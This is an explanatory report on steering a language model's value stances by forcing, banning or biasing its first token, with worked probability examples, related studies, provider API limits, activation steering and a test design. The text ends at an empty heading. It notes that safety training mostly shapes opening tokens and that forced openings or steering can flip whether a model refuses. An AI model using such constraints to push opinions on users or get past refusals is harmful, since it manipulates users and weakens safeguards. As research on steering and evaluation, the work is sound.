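# Forcing a language model's first token to align its answers with a chosen value position

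## How the first token shapes the rest of an answer

A large language model writes its answer one token at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. A token is usually a word or part of a word, and sometimes a punctuation mark. A first-token constraint is any rule that fixes, bans or reweights the first token a model generates and leaves the rest to the model. For example, whoever runs the model can fix the first token as "Yes" or forbid "No".

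This report concerns forcing the first token on questions of value, where people disagree and no reference work settles the dispute. If someone asks a model whether eating meat is wrong and forces it to begin with "Yes", the rest of the answer has to continue from that word. The answer may then argue that eating meat is wrong, or it may continue "Yes, many people think so, but..." and reach the conclusion it would have reached anyway. Which of these happens, and how often, depends on how the model generates text.

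### Writing one token at a time

Call the question x and the answer y, a sequence of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ. The probability that the model writes exactly this answer is a product with one factor for each token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", so the first factor is the probability of the first token given the question, the second is the probability of the second token given the question and the first token, and so on. The formula is exact, because the probability of any sequence can be factored this way.

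To obtain each factor, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can write. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a function called softmax turns the whole list into probabilities that add up to one:

p(v) = exp(zᵥ / T) / Σ exp(z / T)

Here zᵥ is the logit of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. The program then draws a token at random with these probabilities, or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding), adds it to the text and runs the network again.

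Anyone with access to the logits can change them before the softmax. Adding a number b, called a logit bias, to one token's logit multiplies that token's odds relative to every other token by exp(b) when T is 1. Setting a token's logit to minus infinity gives it a probability of zero, and the softmax distributes all the probability among the other tokens. *DoubtLess* (2026), a paper on shortening the reasoning of language models, describes ordinary sampling as discarding improbable tokens in this way.

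The model computes the second token from the question and the first token, with no separate record of how the first token got there. The probabilities for what comes next are therefore the same whether the model sampled "Yes" or an engineer inserted it.

### Changing one factor of the product

A first-token constraint replaces the model's distribution over first tokens, p(v | x), with another distribution, q(v). Forcing "Yes" sets q("Yes") to 1. Every later factor in the product stays the same.

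Now let S be the set of all finished answers that take a certain stance. Each answer begins with exactly one token, so the probability of landing in S splits up according to that token. Under the constraint it is

P(S) = Σᵥ q(v) · P(S | x, v)

and without the constraint the same formula holds with p(v | x) in place of q(v). The term P(S | x, v) is the probability that an answer to x which opens with v ends up taking the stance. It belongs to the model and the question, and no choice of q alters it.

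The following example uses invented figures. Suppose the question is whether eating meat is wrong, S is the set of answers that conclude it is, and the model has only three possible openings.

| First token | Ordinary probability | Chance that the answer then ends in S | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| "No" | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| "It" (as in "It depends") | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.105 |

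Without intervention, the model takes the stance about 20 percent of the time. Forcing the first token to be "Yes" raises that to 90 percent. Banning "No" as the first token raises it only to 24 percent, because most of the probability of "No" shifts to "It".

No constraint on the first token can raise P(S) above 90 percent here, the probability that the model stays with the most favourable opening, because P(S) is a weighted average and an average cannot exceed its largest member. The remaining 10 percent are answers that open with "Yes" but end at a different position, and those that end at the model's usual position are cases of reversion. The constraint also adds no new continuations. If an argument from animal suffering is three times as likely as an argument from climate after "Yes", it stays three times as likely whether "Yes" was sampled freely or forced.

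Reweighting can still have a large effect. If an opening is very rare but leads to the stance nearly every time, forcing the model to start with it makes a rare kind of answer the normal one.

### How much hangs on the first token in practice

A real model can word a stance in far too many ways to add up one by one, so researchers estimate the terms of the sum by sampling. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) applied the formula above in this way at every position in an answer by GPT-3.5. At each position they took the likely alternative tokens, let the model finish the text many times from each, had a second model extract the final answer from each completion, and weighted the results by the token's probability.

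The first token seems to matter a good deal. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, took the ten most probable first tokens for a question and continued greedily from each. With ordinary greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-2 Large solved 34.8 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. Choosing the continuation with the highest-confidence final answer raised this to 63.2 percent. Part of the gain comes from this selection, but the worked solutions were already among the model's continuations, following first tokens that greedy decoding does not choose. Sampling ten answers and taking the majority reached only 40.6 percent, which Wang and Zhou attribute to a lack of variety in the first token.

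Branching later in the answer was mostly less effective. In one math problem, an answer that began with a wrong "5" rarely recovered. But branching in the middle could still work when the task was to decide whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used a method closer to forcing a token. They gave the model a prefill, which is text placed at the start of its turn for it to continue, consisting only of the first token of the correct answer to a factual question. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model. A plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy in their checks on Llama-3.1.

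In the study's tests on factual questions, supplying the correct first token fixed about two-thirds of the errors when that token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but under a third when it had ranked below the top thousand. If the same holds for values, forcing the first token would work best when the model was already close to the chosen position and worst when it was far away, which is where someone would most want to use it. This is a guess, because a factual question gives the model a stored answer to complete, and it is not obvious what plays that part when the first token is a moral verdict.

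An answer that starts well can also go wrong later. In one case that Bigelow and colleagues plotted, the correct answer to a film question, Robin Tunney, stayed the most likely outcome until token 34, where the distribution collapsed onto a wrong answer, Mia Sara. A model's preference can also form well before the text shows it. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a small Qwen model simple arithmetic questions and required several lines of text before a yes-or-no verdict. At each step they computed the probability of each verdict, summing over a fixed list of wordings. In the main versions of the task, the preference settled on average 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict could be read from the text. An imposed opening may therefore conflict with a preference that the question has already produced, and that preference could return in the text that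 follows.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) defines prefill awareness as a model's ability to distinguish text that someone else supplied in its turn from text it produced itself. A model with this ability could backtrack after a forced "Yes" that is out of character. The formula would still hold, since P(S | x, v) already includes any such reaction, but backtracking would lower the limit on how well forcing the first token can align the model's answers.

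### What counts as a value stance

A value stance is the position an answer takes on a question where people disagree about values. Whether eating meat is wrong is a convenient example because the question is ordinary and disputed. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), a study of language models on tasks without a consensus answer, includes the question "Should People Become Vegetarian?" *Speciesism in AI* (2025) tested a range of models on statements that discriminate against animals. The models judged the use of animals for meat morally wrong in 28 percent of cases, compared with 49 percent for fur. Forcing the answer "Yes, it is wrong" would therefore usually go against a model's default.

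A factual answer is different because someone can check it. Forcing "No" in response to "Does beef contain vitamin B12?" produces an error, whereas forcing "No" on the moral question produces an answer that many thoughtful people would give.

*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests whether models hold the same stance when a prompt invites them to argue either side of a public controversy. It counts refusals separately from answers that claim a lack of information, and it does not count a neutral answer, one that weighs both sides and favors neither, as a refusal. These distinctions matter because a constraint can make one stance more likely by making refusals or neutral answers less likely, without changing the probability of the opposing stance. The share that could come from refusals depends on the model. In the *VAL-Bench* test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused about 30 percent of prompts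 and GPT-4.1 refused about 0.05 percent.

An answer can open with "Yes" without taking the moral position that the word seems to signal. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) notes that when a model is asked separately whether it approves of an action and whether it opposes it, it too often answers yes to both or no to both. Its experiments, on twenty moral dilemmas and ten recent models, separate the model's stance from its bias towards a particular word, a position in the list of options, and the affirmative verdict itself. A "Yes" can also rest on reasons that aren't moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Vegetarianism* points out that people give up meat for their health or because they dislike it, as well as on moral grounds. An answer to "Should people become vegetarian?" could therefore open with "Yes" and discuss only cholesterol.

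Facts and values appear to share a representation inside the model. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, identified the main direction in a Qwen model's internal activity that separated support from opposition on 175 value statements. It aligned almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.995) with the direction that separated true from false statements about alphabetical order. This evidence is indirect, because the study worked on internal activity and forced no tokens. But it suggests that the difference between a factual answer and a value stance comes from the question, and that experiments on facts have some bearing on values, even though their numerical results do not carry over.

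### Stance, reasoning and robustness

P(S) is the probability that a finished answer takes the chosen stance under a given constraint. Its measured counterpart is stance adherence, the share of finished answers that hold the stance when someone judges the whole text.

The formula does not measure whether the reasoning suffers. A careful argument against eating meat and a string of invented statistics both belong to S and count the same. This is a particular concern when the verdict comes first, because the reasons that follow may be post-hoc, having played no part in settling the answer.

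P(S | x, v) may not be robust because it depends on x. It can change with the wording of the question, its language or the earlier conversation, and it also changes with the model. A figure of 90 percent for one phrasing doesn't guarantee any minimum for another.

### From control codes to alignment training

The idea of steering a whole text from its first token predates chat assistants. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on text in which every sequence began with a control code, a label such as "Wikipedia", "Books" or "Reviews" that named the source. The model learned p(y | c), the distribution of text given the code c, so a user could choose the kind of text by choosing a code. One of their examples bears on values, probably more than they intended. Given the words "Anarchism is", the model continued with an encyclopedic definition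 of a political philosophy under the Wikipedia code, but under the Books code it continued that anarchism is the only true and practical form of socialism.

So one token at the front moved the text from description to advocacy. But the model had learned what that token meant by training on 140 gigabytes of labelled text, and the user supplied the token as input. A first-token constraint on an ordinary model relies on whatever "Yes" or "No" already leads to. Later work also trained models to use special tokens. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) describes a token that a model learns to write before it declines a request. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) describes learned tokens that users can combine to ask for several properties at once, such as a language and a length.

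Later work found that alignment training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, has much of its effect on the opening tokens. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had aligned models answer 1,000 queries and compared each token with what the base model, before alignment, would have written there. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7 percent of the time and among its top three 92.2 percent of the time. The differences were largest at the start and shrank as the answer went on. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", a base model could write a fluent answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that the effects of safety training are also concentrated in the opening tokens, a pattern they call shallow alignment.

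This makes it plausible that an imposed opening could shift an answer about as much as some training does. It is weaker evidence that an opening can control the values an answer expresses. The tokens that Lin and colleagues saw change most were words like "Thank", "However" and "sorry", which affect the manner of an answer and sometimes whether the model answers at all. They also used small models from 2023 and did not test whether a model's view on a topic such as eating meat depends on its first few words.

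## Choosing the token, its position and the strength of the constraint

### Forcing, banning, biasing and prefilling

When a token is forced, the only uncertainty is whether the model stays with that opening. The effect of banning a token depends on what the model would write instead. A logit bias can make a token more or less likely without forcing or banning it. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, the bias can range from −100 to 100, and values near the two ends should ban or force the token.

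Prefilling one token is the same as forcing that token. A longer prefill, such as "Yes, eating meat is wrong because", fixes several factors of the product and puts the verdict itself into the text. Some longer version of an opening always does at least as well as the opening alone. P(S | x, "Yes") is an average over all the tokens that could follow "Yes", so at least one of them must lead to the stance at least as often as the average. But with a longer prefill, the person applying the constraint writes more of the answer, so a result from a ten-word prefill gives little evidence of what one token can do.

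Prefilling was first used more to control format than opinion. Anthropic, which makes Claude, used to advise developers to prefill an opening brace so that Claude would skip its introduction and immediately write a JSON object (a structured data format). Test designers also use prefilling to make a model start its answer to a multiple-choice question with an option letter. If a model has learned to write a special token as a switch, such as the refusal token of Jain and colleagues, developers can also set a probability threshold above which that token is used.

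A token can also be added to the model's input. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, the researchers appended a trained token to the user's prompt and left the model's weights frozen. They trained each token to produce nearly the same output probabilities as a written instruction such as "Answer in French". Because the token changes x, the text the model answers, it can change every factor of the product, whereas a forced output token changes only one. The researchers tested 15 behaviours involving language, length, formatting or sentence count, which they chose over subjective behaviours because a program can check them. The results therefore do not show whether a steering token could convey a moral position.

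### Before the reasoning, after it, or without it

Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer. Call the trace r. The probability of the whole output is then

p(r, y | x) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

and there is a first token in each factor, one that opens the trace and one that opens the answer.

If the model does not reason first, r is empty and the forced token comes before everything else the model writes, so it can influence the whole argument. The token does not change how the model processed the question, because a token cannot affect the activations (the network's internal values) at earlier positions.

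A token at the start of the reasoning trace affects the answer only through the reasoning. It might change which considerations the model takes up, but its influence on the verdict is probably weak, because the model can change direction at any later token, and OpenAI says its models' reasoning runs from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. The model can also still begin its answer with "No".

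At the start of the answer after the reasoning, the position is reversed. The forced token fixes how the visible answer opens, but the trace already exists and the token cannot change it. The probability of the stance becomes an average over traces:

P(S) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · Σᵥ q(v) · P(S | x, r, v)

If most reasoning traces conclude that eating meat is permissible, a forced "Yes, it is wrong" contradicts the text just before it, and P(S | x, r, "Yes") may be low. If the model does stay with "Yes", it may defend a view that it rejected in its reasoning.

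Some models start by generating a special marker that opens their reasoning trace. A rule that forces "Yes" as the first generated token replaces this marker, and the model may then skip its reasoning altogether. If the aim is to constrain the answer, the rule should apply only after the marker that closes the trace.

### How large a bias to use

The figures in this example are invented. A model opens its answer to a moral question with "Yes" with probability 0.20, with "No" with probability 0.70, and with something else with probability 0.10. The chances that the answer then ends in the target stance are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.40. Without a constraint the model takes the stance with probability

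0.20 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.255

At a temperature of 1, adding a bias of +2 to the logit of "Yes" multiplies its weight by exp(2), or about 7.39, raising it from 0.20 to 1.478. The other weights still sum to 0.80, so the new probability of "Yes" is 1.478 / 2.278, or about 0.65. The chance of ending in the target stance rises to about 0.62.

To find the bias that gives "Yes" a chosen probability t, starting from p, take the difference between the logarithms of the odds:

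b = ln(t / (1 − t)) − ln(p / (1 − p))

Raising the probability of "Yes" from 0.20 to 0.95 requires a logit bias of about 4.33, because the odds rise from 0.25 to 19, a factor of 76, and ln 76 is about 4.33. If "Yes" had started at a probability of 0.001, the same target would require a bias of about 9.85.

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a model that stays with "Yes" only half the time.

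| Constraint | Probability of opening with "Yes" | Ends in the stance, if 0.90 stay with "Yes" | Ends in the stance, if 0.50 stay with "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.255 | 0.175 |
| +2 on "Yes" | 0.65 | 0.617 | 0.357 |
| Ban on "No" | 0.67 | 0.733 | 0.467 |
| +4.33 on "Yes" | 0.95 | 0.860 | 0.480 |
| "Yes" forced | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.500 |

Once "Yes" has a probability of 0.95, forcing it adds only four points in one case and two in the other. For the model that often abandons its opening, no bias achieves more than 0.50, and exceeding that requires a different or longer opening. For this model, banning "No" works nearly as well as forcing "Yes". Banning "No" had much less effect in the previous section's example, where "It depends" was the most likely opening.

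Temperature changes the strength of a bias. If the program adds the bias before dividing by the temperature, a bias of +2 at a temperature of 0.5 multiplies the odds by exp(4), about 55. With greedy decoding, a bias either has no effect or determines the first token. "No" starts 3.5 times as likely as "Yes" here, and ln 3.5 is about 1.25, so with a bias of 1.2 every answer still opens with "No", while with 1.3 every answer opens with "Yes". Readers of a study therefore need the temperature as well as the bias to know how strong the constraint was.

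The formula also requires p. On models that support the option, OpenAI provides the log probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, which give p if the chosen opening is among them. For a rarer opening, forcing is simpler than guessing a bias.

### Tokens that miss the stance

Most tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) have separate entries for "Yes", "yes", "YES" and " Yes" with a leading space, and a rule that names one of them doesn't apply to the others. This matters most for bans. Suppose that the 0.70 for "No" in the example consists of 0.60 for "No" and 0.10 for " No" with a leading space. Banning both raises the stance to 0.73, but banning only "No" raises it to 0.56, because " No" takes a share of the freed probability. Even a ban on both would still allow "Nope" and "Not".

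A trailing space in a prefill can also cause problems. In an older example from Anthropic, the prefill "Hello, my name is" ends without a space, and the model continues with " Claude", where the space is part of the next token. Claude's interface returned an error if a prefill ended in a space. In a model that accepts a trailing space, it can produce a token sequence that was rare in its training data, which might affect the answer for reasons unrelated to the stance.

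A long word may be split into several tokens, so forcing the first token fixes only part of the word. If "Impermissible" begins with the token "Imp", the model can continue it as "Important considerations exist on both sides". Tokenizers also differ between models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Haiku 5.5's tokenizer produces more tokens for the same text than its predecessor's. Anyone moving a constraint to a new model has to look up the tokens again.

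Other single-token openings, such as "It", "The", "Well" and "Great", carry no stance. They can begin an answer on either side, so the chance of reaching the chosen stance after one of them may be close to the baseline. Forcing one can still change the tone or make the model answer where it would have refused.

"Yes" has a further weakness, because its meaning depends on the question. It condemns eating meat in answer to "Is eating meat wrong?" but defends it in answer to "Is eating meat acceptable?" After a negative question such as "Isn't there anything wrong with eating meat?", even human readers are unsure what a bare "yes" would mean. Forcing "Yes" on a mixed list of questions therefore pushes the model to agree with the wording, and the push towards any one set of values may cancel out. An experimenter can avoid this by fixing the target stance first and then choosing the token that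 expresses it for each question. To check the result, the experimenter can ask each question in both directions, forcing "Yes" for one wording and "No" for the other. If the stance holds under "Yes" but not under "No", part of the apparent success comes from the affirmative word. This is plausible because models often answer yes both when asked whether they approve of an action and when asked whether they oppose it.

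### What providers accepted in November 2026

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can apply all of these constraints. Users of a commercial service can apply only those the provider accepts, and by November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accepted few of them on their newest models.

Anthropic has been withdrawing support for prefills. It rejects requests that prefill the answer of Claude Fable 5.1, as it did for Fable 5, and directs developers to instructions in the system prompt (standing text that the model reads before the conversation). When it released Claude Haiku 5.5 on October 7, it also warned that prefills written for Haiku 4.5 can now return an error, as can settings for temperature and similar sampling parameters. A system prompt is a poor substitute for a forced token in an experiment because it changes x, so a difference in the answers could come from any factor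 of the product.

OpenAI still documents the logit bias but warns that support for parameters varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. Microsoft said in May 2026 that the OpenAI reasoning models it offered through its Azure cloud service, which then went up to GPT-5.5, supported neither the logit bias nor the log probabilities needed to choose one. A logit bias is therefore most likely to be available on an older model that does not reason, such as GPT-4.1, which OpenAI still listed in October without a shutdown date.

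OpenAI's logit bias applies to the whole completion, not just the first token. A bias of +100 on "Yes" should make the model write "Yes" over and over, and a ban on "No" removes the word from the whole answer. The obvious fix is to generate one token with the bias, then send it back as the start of the answer with the bias removed, but OpenAI lists no request parameter for continuing an unfinished answer. The repeated "Yes" is still useful as a test, because if a bias of +100 does not produce it, the service is ignoring the parameter.

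Providers also restrict the available positions. OpenAI rejects requests to switch reasoning off for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and returns at most a summary of the reasoning, so users cannot check how the trace began. According to Anthropic, thinking is also always on for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Developers can still stop Claude Sonnet 5.5 from thinking before it answers if they set its effort to "high" or lower. Studies of forced tokens in answers without reasoning therefore describe a setting that users can no longer choose for most of these models.

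A schema may still offer an indirect way to force the start of a reasoning model's answer. OpenAI lets developers supply a schema that the model's reply must match, and Microsoft listed this feature as available on nearly all the reasoning models it covered. A schema whose first field allows only "Yes", followed by a field for the reasons, should act much like a token forced at the start of the answer. Neither company presents the feature as a way to impose an opinion, and a model may argue differently inside a data structure than in ordinary prose, but this looks like the closest equivalent for testing these models.

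### Steering one position through the model's activations

Activation steering instead leaves the choice of the first token to the model and changes the internal computation that produces it. Researchers add a vector (a list of numbers representing a direction) to the model's activations, often at every token the model generates. In October 2026, Zhu and Zhu tested a much shorter intervention in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steering only the last token of the prompt or five tokens starting there.

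To find a direction for politeness, for example, the researchers averaged the activations for 100 polite sentences and for 100 impolite ones and took the difference. They used 50 separate examples to choose the layer and strength that changed behaviour most while keeping at least 80 percent of the model's ordinary test score. They tested four open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on safety, sentiment, politeness and two ways of formatting the final answer to a mathematics problem.

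Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the response and reduced accuracy less. In one example, intervening only at the last prompt token led the model to write "Sorry" and refuse a request for drug synthesis. In the formatting tasks, the researchers intervened before the model began its solution, yet the effect appeared in the last line, after all the reasoning. Plain prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the answer in a box, while steering did better on safety and on leaving the box out, which the models didn't usually do.

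Strength and duration partly trade off here too. Zhu and Zhu derived the strength β at which steering one position j should roughly match a weaker push λ at many positions:

β = λ · (Σᵢ aᵢ) / aⱼ

Here aᵢ is the attention weight of position i, which measures how much the current computation draws on that position, and the sum runs over all the steered positions. If five positions receive equal attention, steering only one of them needs five times the strength. In a check on a 7-billion-parameter model, the strength given by this formula produced the closest match to the attention mechanism's output of the values the researchers tried. They caution that the best strength for behaviour may differ.

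Steering also avoids the limit on a first-token constraint. Later tokens depend directly on the altered activation, so steering can change P(S | x, v) itself. In the worked example, it could in principle raise the model's chance of staying with "Yes" above 0.50.

Whether it works that way is unsettled. Zhu and Zhu point out that the effect might persist in the model's internal state or depend on the words the model writes after the intervention. If it depends on the words, forcing the same opening words could work almost as well without access to the model's activations. The formatting results seem to favour the internal state, since the opening of a mathematics solution rarely determines whether its last line contains a box. But none of the five tasks asked a model to take a side on a disputed question, and a model's moral verdicts may be harder to change than its formatting.

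## Measuring the stance and the reasoning of an answer

### Why the first token cannot be the measure

When an experimenter forces a model to open with "Yes", that token is part of the treatment, so only the text after it can show whether the answer took the stance. The first token is also a poor measure of stance when it isn't forced, which affects the baseline for any comparison.

Researchers often give a model multiple-choice survey questions and record which option letter is most probable as the first token, without letting the model write an answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared this method with the models' written answers in *My Answer is C*. They gave 414 questions about public issues to six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, shuffled the options ten times, and classified the written answers with a trained classifier. In the Llama 2 family, the two methods disagreed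 in 66.2 percent of cases for the smallest model and 13.3 percent for the largest.

Refusals caused much of the mismatch between first-token and written answers. The smallest Llama 2 model declined to answer up to 51.4 percent of the time, yet its first-token probabilities still ranked the options. The prompt caused some of the remaining mismatch. When the instructions included a sample answer of "C", the first-token method picked C about 85 percent of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly. In five of the six models, written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the options were shuffled. Refusals may explain part of this consistency, since a model that declines every version of a question gives the same response each time.

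Those models date from 2023, and the mismatch varies widely among newer ones. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compared models' written ratings of general statements with their output probabilities. Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable answer for 95 to 99 percent of items, but an OLMo model did so for as few as 58 percent. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a test of value judgments that still uses the shortcut, recording the log probability of the option letter at the first generated position. The test rotates the options through all four orders, which corrects for a preference for one position but not for a mismatch between the letter and the written answer.

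### Prefilling a phrase before the option letter

A prefill can make first-token scoring more reliable. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, distinguish two failures. A model may open with a token that is not an option, such as "I" in "I believe the answer is A", or with one that only looks like an option, such as "A" in "A possible answer could be C". To address both, they start the model's turn with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the probabilities after the colon.

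Adding the phrase raised the average accuracy of each of the eight models across 14 benchmarks, by between 1.8 and 25.9 percentage points. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B's most probable first token was a valid option letter 9.5 percent of the time without the phrase and 99.3 percent of the time with it. But on Moral Stories, a test of moral decision-making, Gemma-7B's accuracy fell from 77.5 to 64.3 percent.

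The remedy works less well for attitudes than for these benchmarks, which have correct answers. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten open models simulate 32 million answers by American and German survey respondents. Compared with plain first-token scoring, adding the phrase "My answer is" significantly improved the match with real respondents in only one of four surveys, and slightly worsened it in another. Letting the model answer freely and classifying the text afterwards improved the match in all four.

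They also checked whether a simulated respondent gave the same answer when the options appeared as words or letters, in the original or reverse order. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their largest models scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.32 with the added phrase and 0.76 with classified free text. The task was to predict other people's opinions, so the figures may not apply to a model's own stance. But a measure that changes when the options are reversed detects the effect of a forced token poorly.

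Measuring stance from free text does not solve every problem. On 206 questions from the World Values Survey, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, found that neither token probabilities nor generated text was consistently more robust to changes in prompt format. Free text also requires enough samples. They calculate that an option with a 10 percent probability has an 81 percent chance of never appearing in five samples at a temperature of 0.7, so an experimenter who draws five answers per question could easily conclude that the model never takes that stance.

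### Order, words and verdicts in yes-no answers

Yes-no questions introduce their own biases. If a model answers "no" when asked whether it approves of an action, the cause may be its stance, a bias toward the word "no", or the order in which the prompt listed the options. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, July 2026) separated these possibilities using twenty moral dilemmas on subjects such as sacrificing one person for others and assisted dying. The study flipped each logically irrelevant feature of the question in balanced pairs, so that the feature's effect either cancels out or can be measured.

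Huang first had the models rate separately how acceptable the action and the alternative were, using three wordings and scales of 0 to 10 and 0 to 100 in both directions. Subtracting the alternative's average rating from the action's gives a graded stance between −1 and +1. The stance varied little across these 24 forms in frontier models, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21, while a small Qwen model answering without extended reasoning had a standard deviation of 0.40. When the models chose freely between the action and the alternative, most chose in line with their ratings (correlations of 0.82 to 0.90), but the correlation for Gemini 3 Flash was 0.31.

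For the yes-no version, Huang asked whether the model approved of the action and whether it opposed it, and printed either "yes" or "no" first. Endorsing the action takes a "yes" to the first question and a "no" to the second. An unbiased model endorses it equally often under both, so for each printed order the bias is

B = P(endorses | "approve") − P(endorses | "oppose")

A pull towards "no" lowers the first probability and raises the second, which makes B negative. Call the bias B₁ when "yes" comes first and B₂ when "no" comes first. Then

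word effect = (B₁ + B₂) / 2

order effect = (B₁ − B₂) / 2

and the two add up to B₁. The effects were large only in the Claude models.

| Model | Bias with "yes" printed first | Order effect | Word effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.32 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, extended reasoning | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.86 | −0.33 | −0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, extended reasoning | −0.39 | −0.12 | −0.27 |

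The total was close to zero for GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models. An unbiased model should say "yes" exactly half the time, averaged over "approve" and "oppose". A model with a bias of −0.32 says "yes" 34 percent of the time, and one with a bias of −0.86 says it 7 percent of the time. Printing "no" first reverses the order effect, so by the formulas above, Sonnet's bias without extended reasoning would be only +0.04, and Haiku's would shrink to −0.20.

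A bias towards "no" might still reflect a tendency to reject things. To test this, Huang replaced the two words with the labels A and B and used each label for each verdict in turn. With these labels, the bias towards either verdict was close to zero in every frontier model, although Haiku's estimate was uncertain by about ±0.2. The order of the options still affected the answers, and Haiku's order effect grew to −0.57.

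The contrast between model families is based on only two Claude models, both of which now have successors. The analysis also leaves out the trials in which Haiku gave no usable answer, which were 28 percent of the main yes-no trials and 35 percent with extended reasoning. The size of the bias depends on phrasing. Nineteen of the dilemmas come from an earlier study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, and with that study's question wording, Sonnet's bias was only −0.12 and disappeared once the two orders were balanced. The GPT and Gemini models always did some reasoning, which shrinks the bias in Claude, but Sonnet still had a bias of −0.21 with extended reasoning, which suggests that reasoning does not explain the whole difference between families.

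### What the bias implies for forcing "Yes" or "No"

The steady ratings suggest that a frontier model has a fairly stable default position against which to measure the effect of a first-token constraint. A yes-no baseline can misstate that position. If Haiku rarely says "yes" to a question, forcing "Yes" may appear to overturn a moral view when it is partly overriding a preference for one word over the other. Forcing "No" may appear to do nothing because the model would have written "No" anyway.

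Huang summarises the bias in a formula that allows a rough comparison with the logit biases of the previous section. If θ is the graded stance, the probability of endorsing the action is

P = σ((θ ± m) / s)

where σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, m is the shift caused by the wording or order, and s measures how gradually the verdict changes with the stance. The sign is plus for "approve" and minus for "oppose". Either way, the log-odds of "yes" shift by m / s. For Sonnet without extended reasoning, the word effect has an m of −0.10, and s lies between 0.14 and 0.19 across the Claude models for which Huang could estimate it. The shift is therefore about −0.5 to −0.7, and if the verdict is the first token, a logit bias of the same size on "Yes" should cancel it.

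The word effect matters most when the model is undecided. If s is 0.165, the effect lowers the probability of "yes" to an "approve" question from 50 to 35 percent when θ is 0, but only from 95 to 92 percent when θ is 0.5. The model is more likely to be undecided on disputed questions, whose answers people would most want to steer. The experimenter should therefore measure the default with ratings as well as yes-no answers, and leave "answer yes or no" out of the prompt because it puts one word before the other.

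None of this shows what a model writes after a forced "Yes". The yes-no trials recorded verdicts without forcing any tokens, so researchers can use them to design a better test but not to predict its result.

### A test with five conditions

The test below compares five conditions, using "eating meat is wrong" as the example target stance. The experimenter phrases each question both ways.

| Condition | "Is eating meat wrong?" | "Is eating meat acceptable?" |
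|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | No forced token | No forced token |
| Target stance | "Yes" | "No" |
| Opposite stance | "No" | "Yes" |
| Neutral token | "The" | "The" |
| Plain instruction | Prompt asks for an answer that eating meat is wrong | Same instruction |

Forcing the opposite stance shows whether the constraint works in both directions or only towards the side the model already favours. Forcing the neutral token shows how much the answer changes only because the model has lost its usual opening, which may have been the start of a refusal. The plain instruction is the obvious alternative to a forced token, and if it works as well, there is little reason to interfere with decoding.

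*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design to study how models give way to users. It places a verdict in the assistant's earlier turn and then has the user push back. Each moral item appears with both verdicts, "wrong" and "acceptable", so at least one goes against what the model would have chosen. In the controls, the user makes a neutral remark or none at all.

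An open-weight model is the easiest to use. *QSTN* (2025) describes software that gives questionnaires to language models. It can compare token probabilities, restricted choices and free answers, and can use another model as a judge. The experimenter should start a new conversation for every answer, keep the temperature constant, and ask for at least two paragraphs. The length limit should be generous because an answer could be cut off before it changes sides.

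The baseline also helps check the set-up. Some unconstrained answers will open with "Yes". Since a sampled "Yes" and a forced one lead to the same continuations, these answers should hold the stance about as often as the forced answers to the same prompt. A clear gap suggests a technical fault, such as forcing a different token from the one the model normally writes.

### Scoring the stance and the reasons

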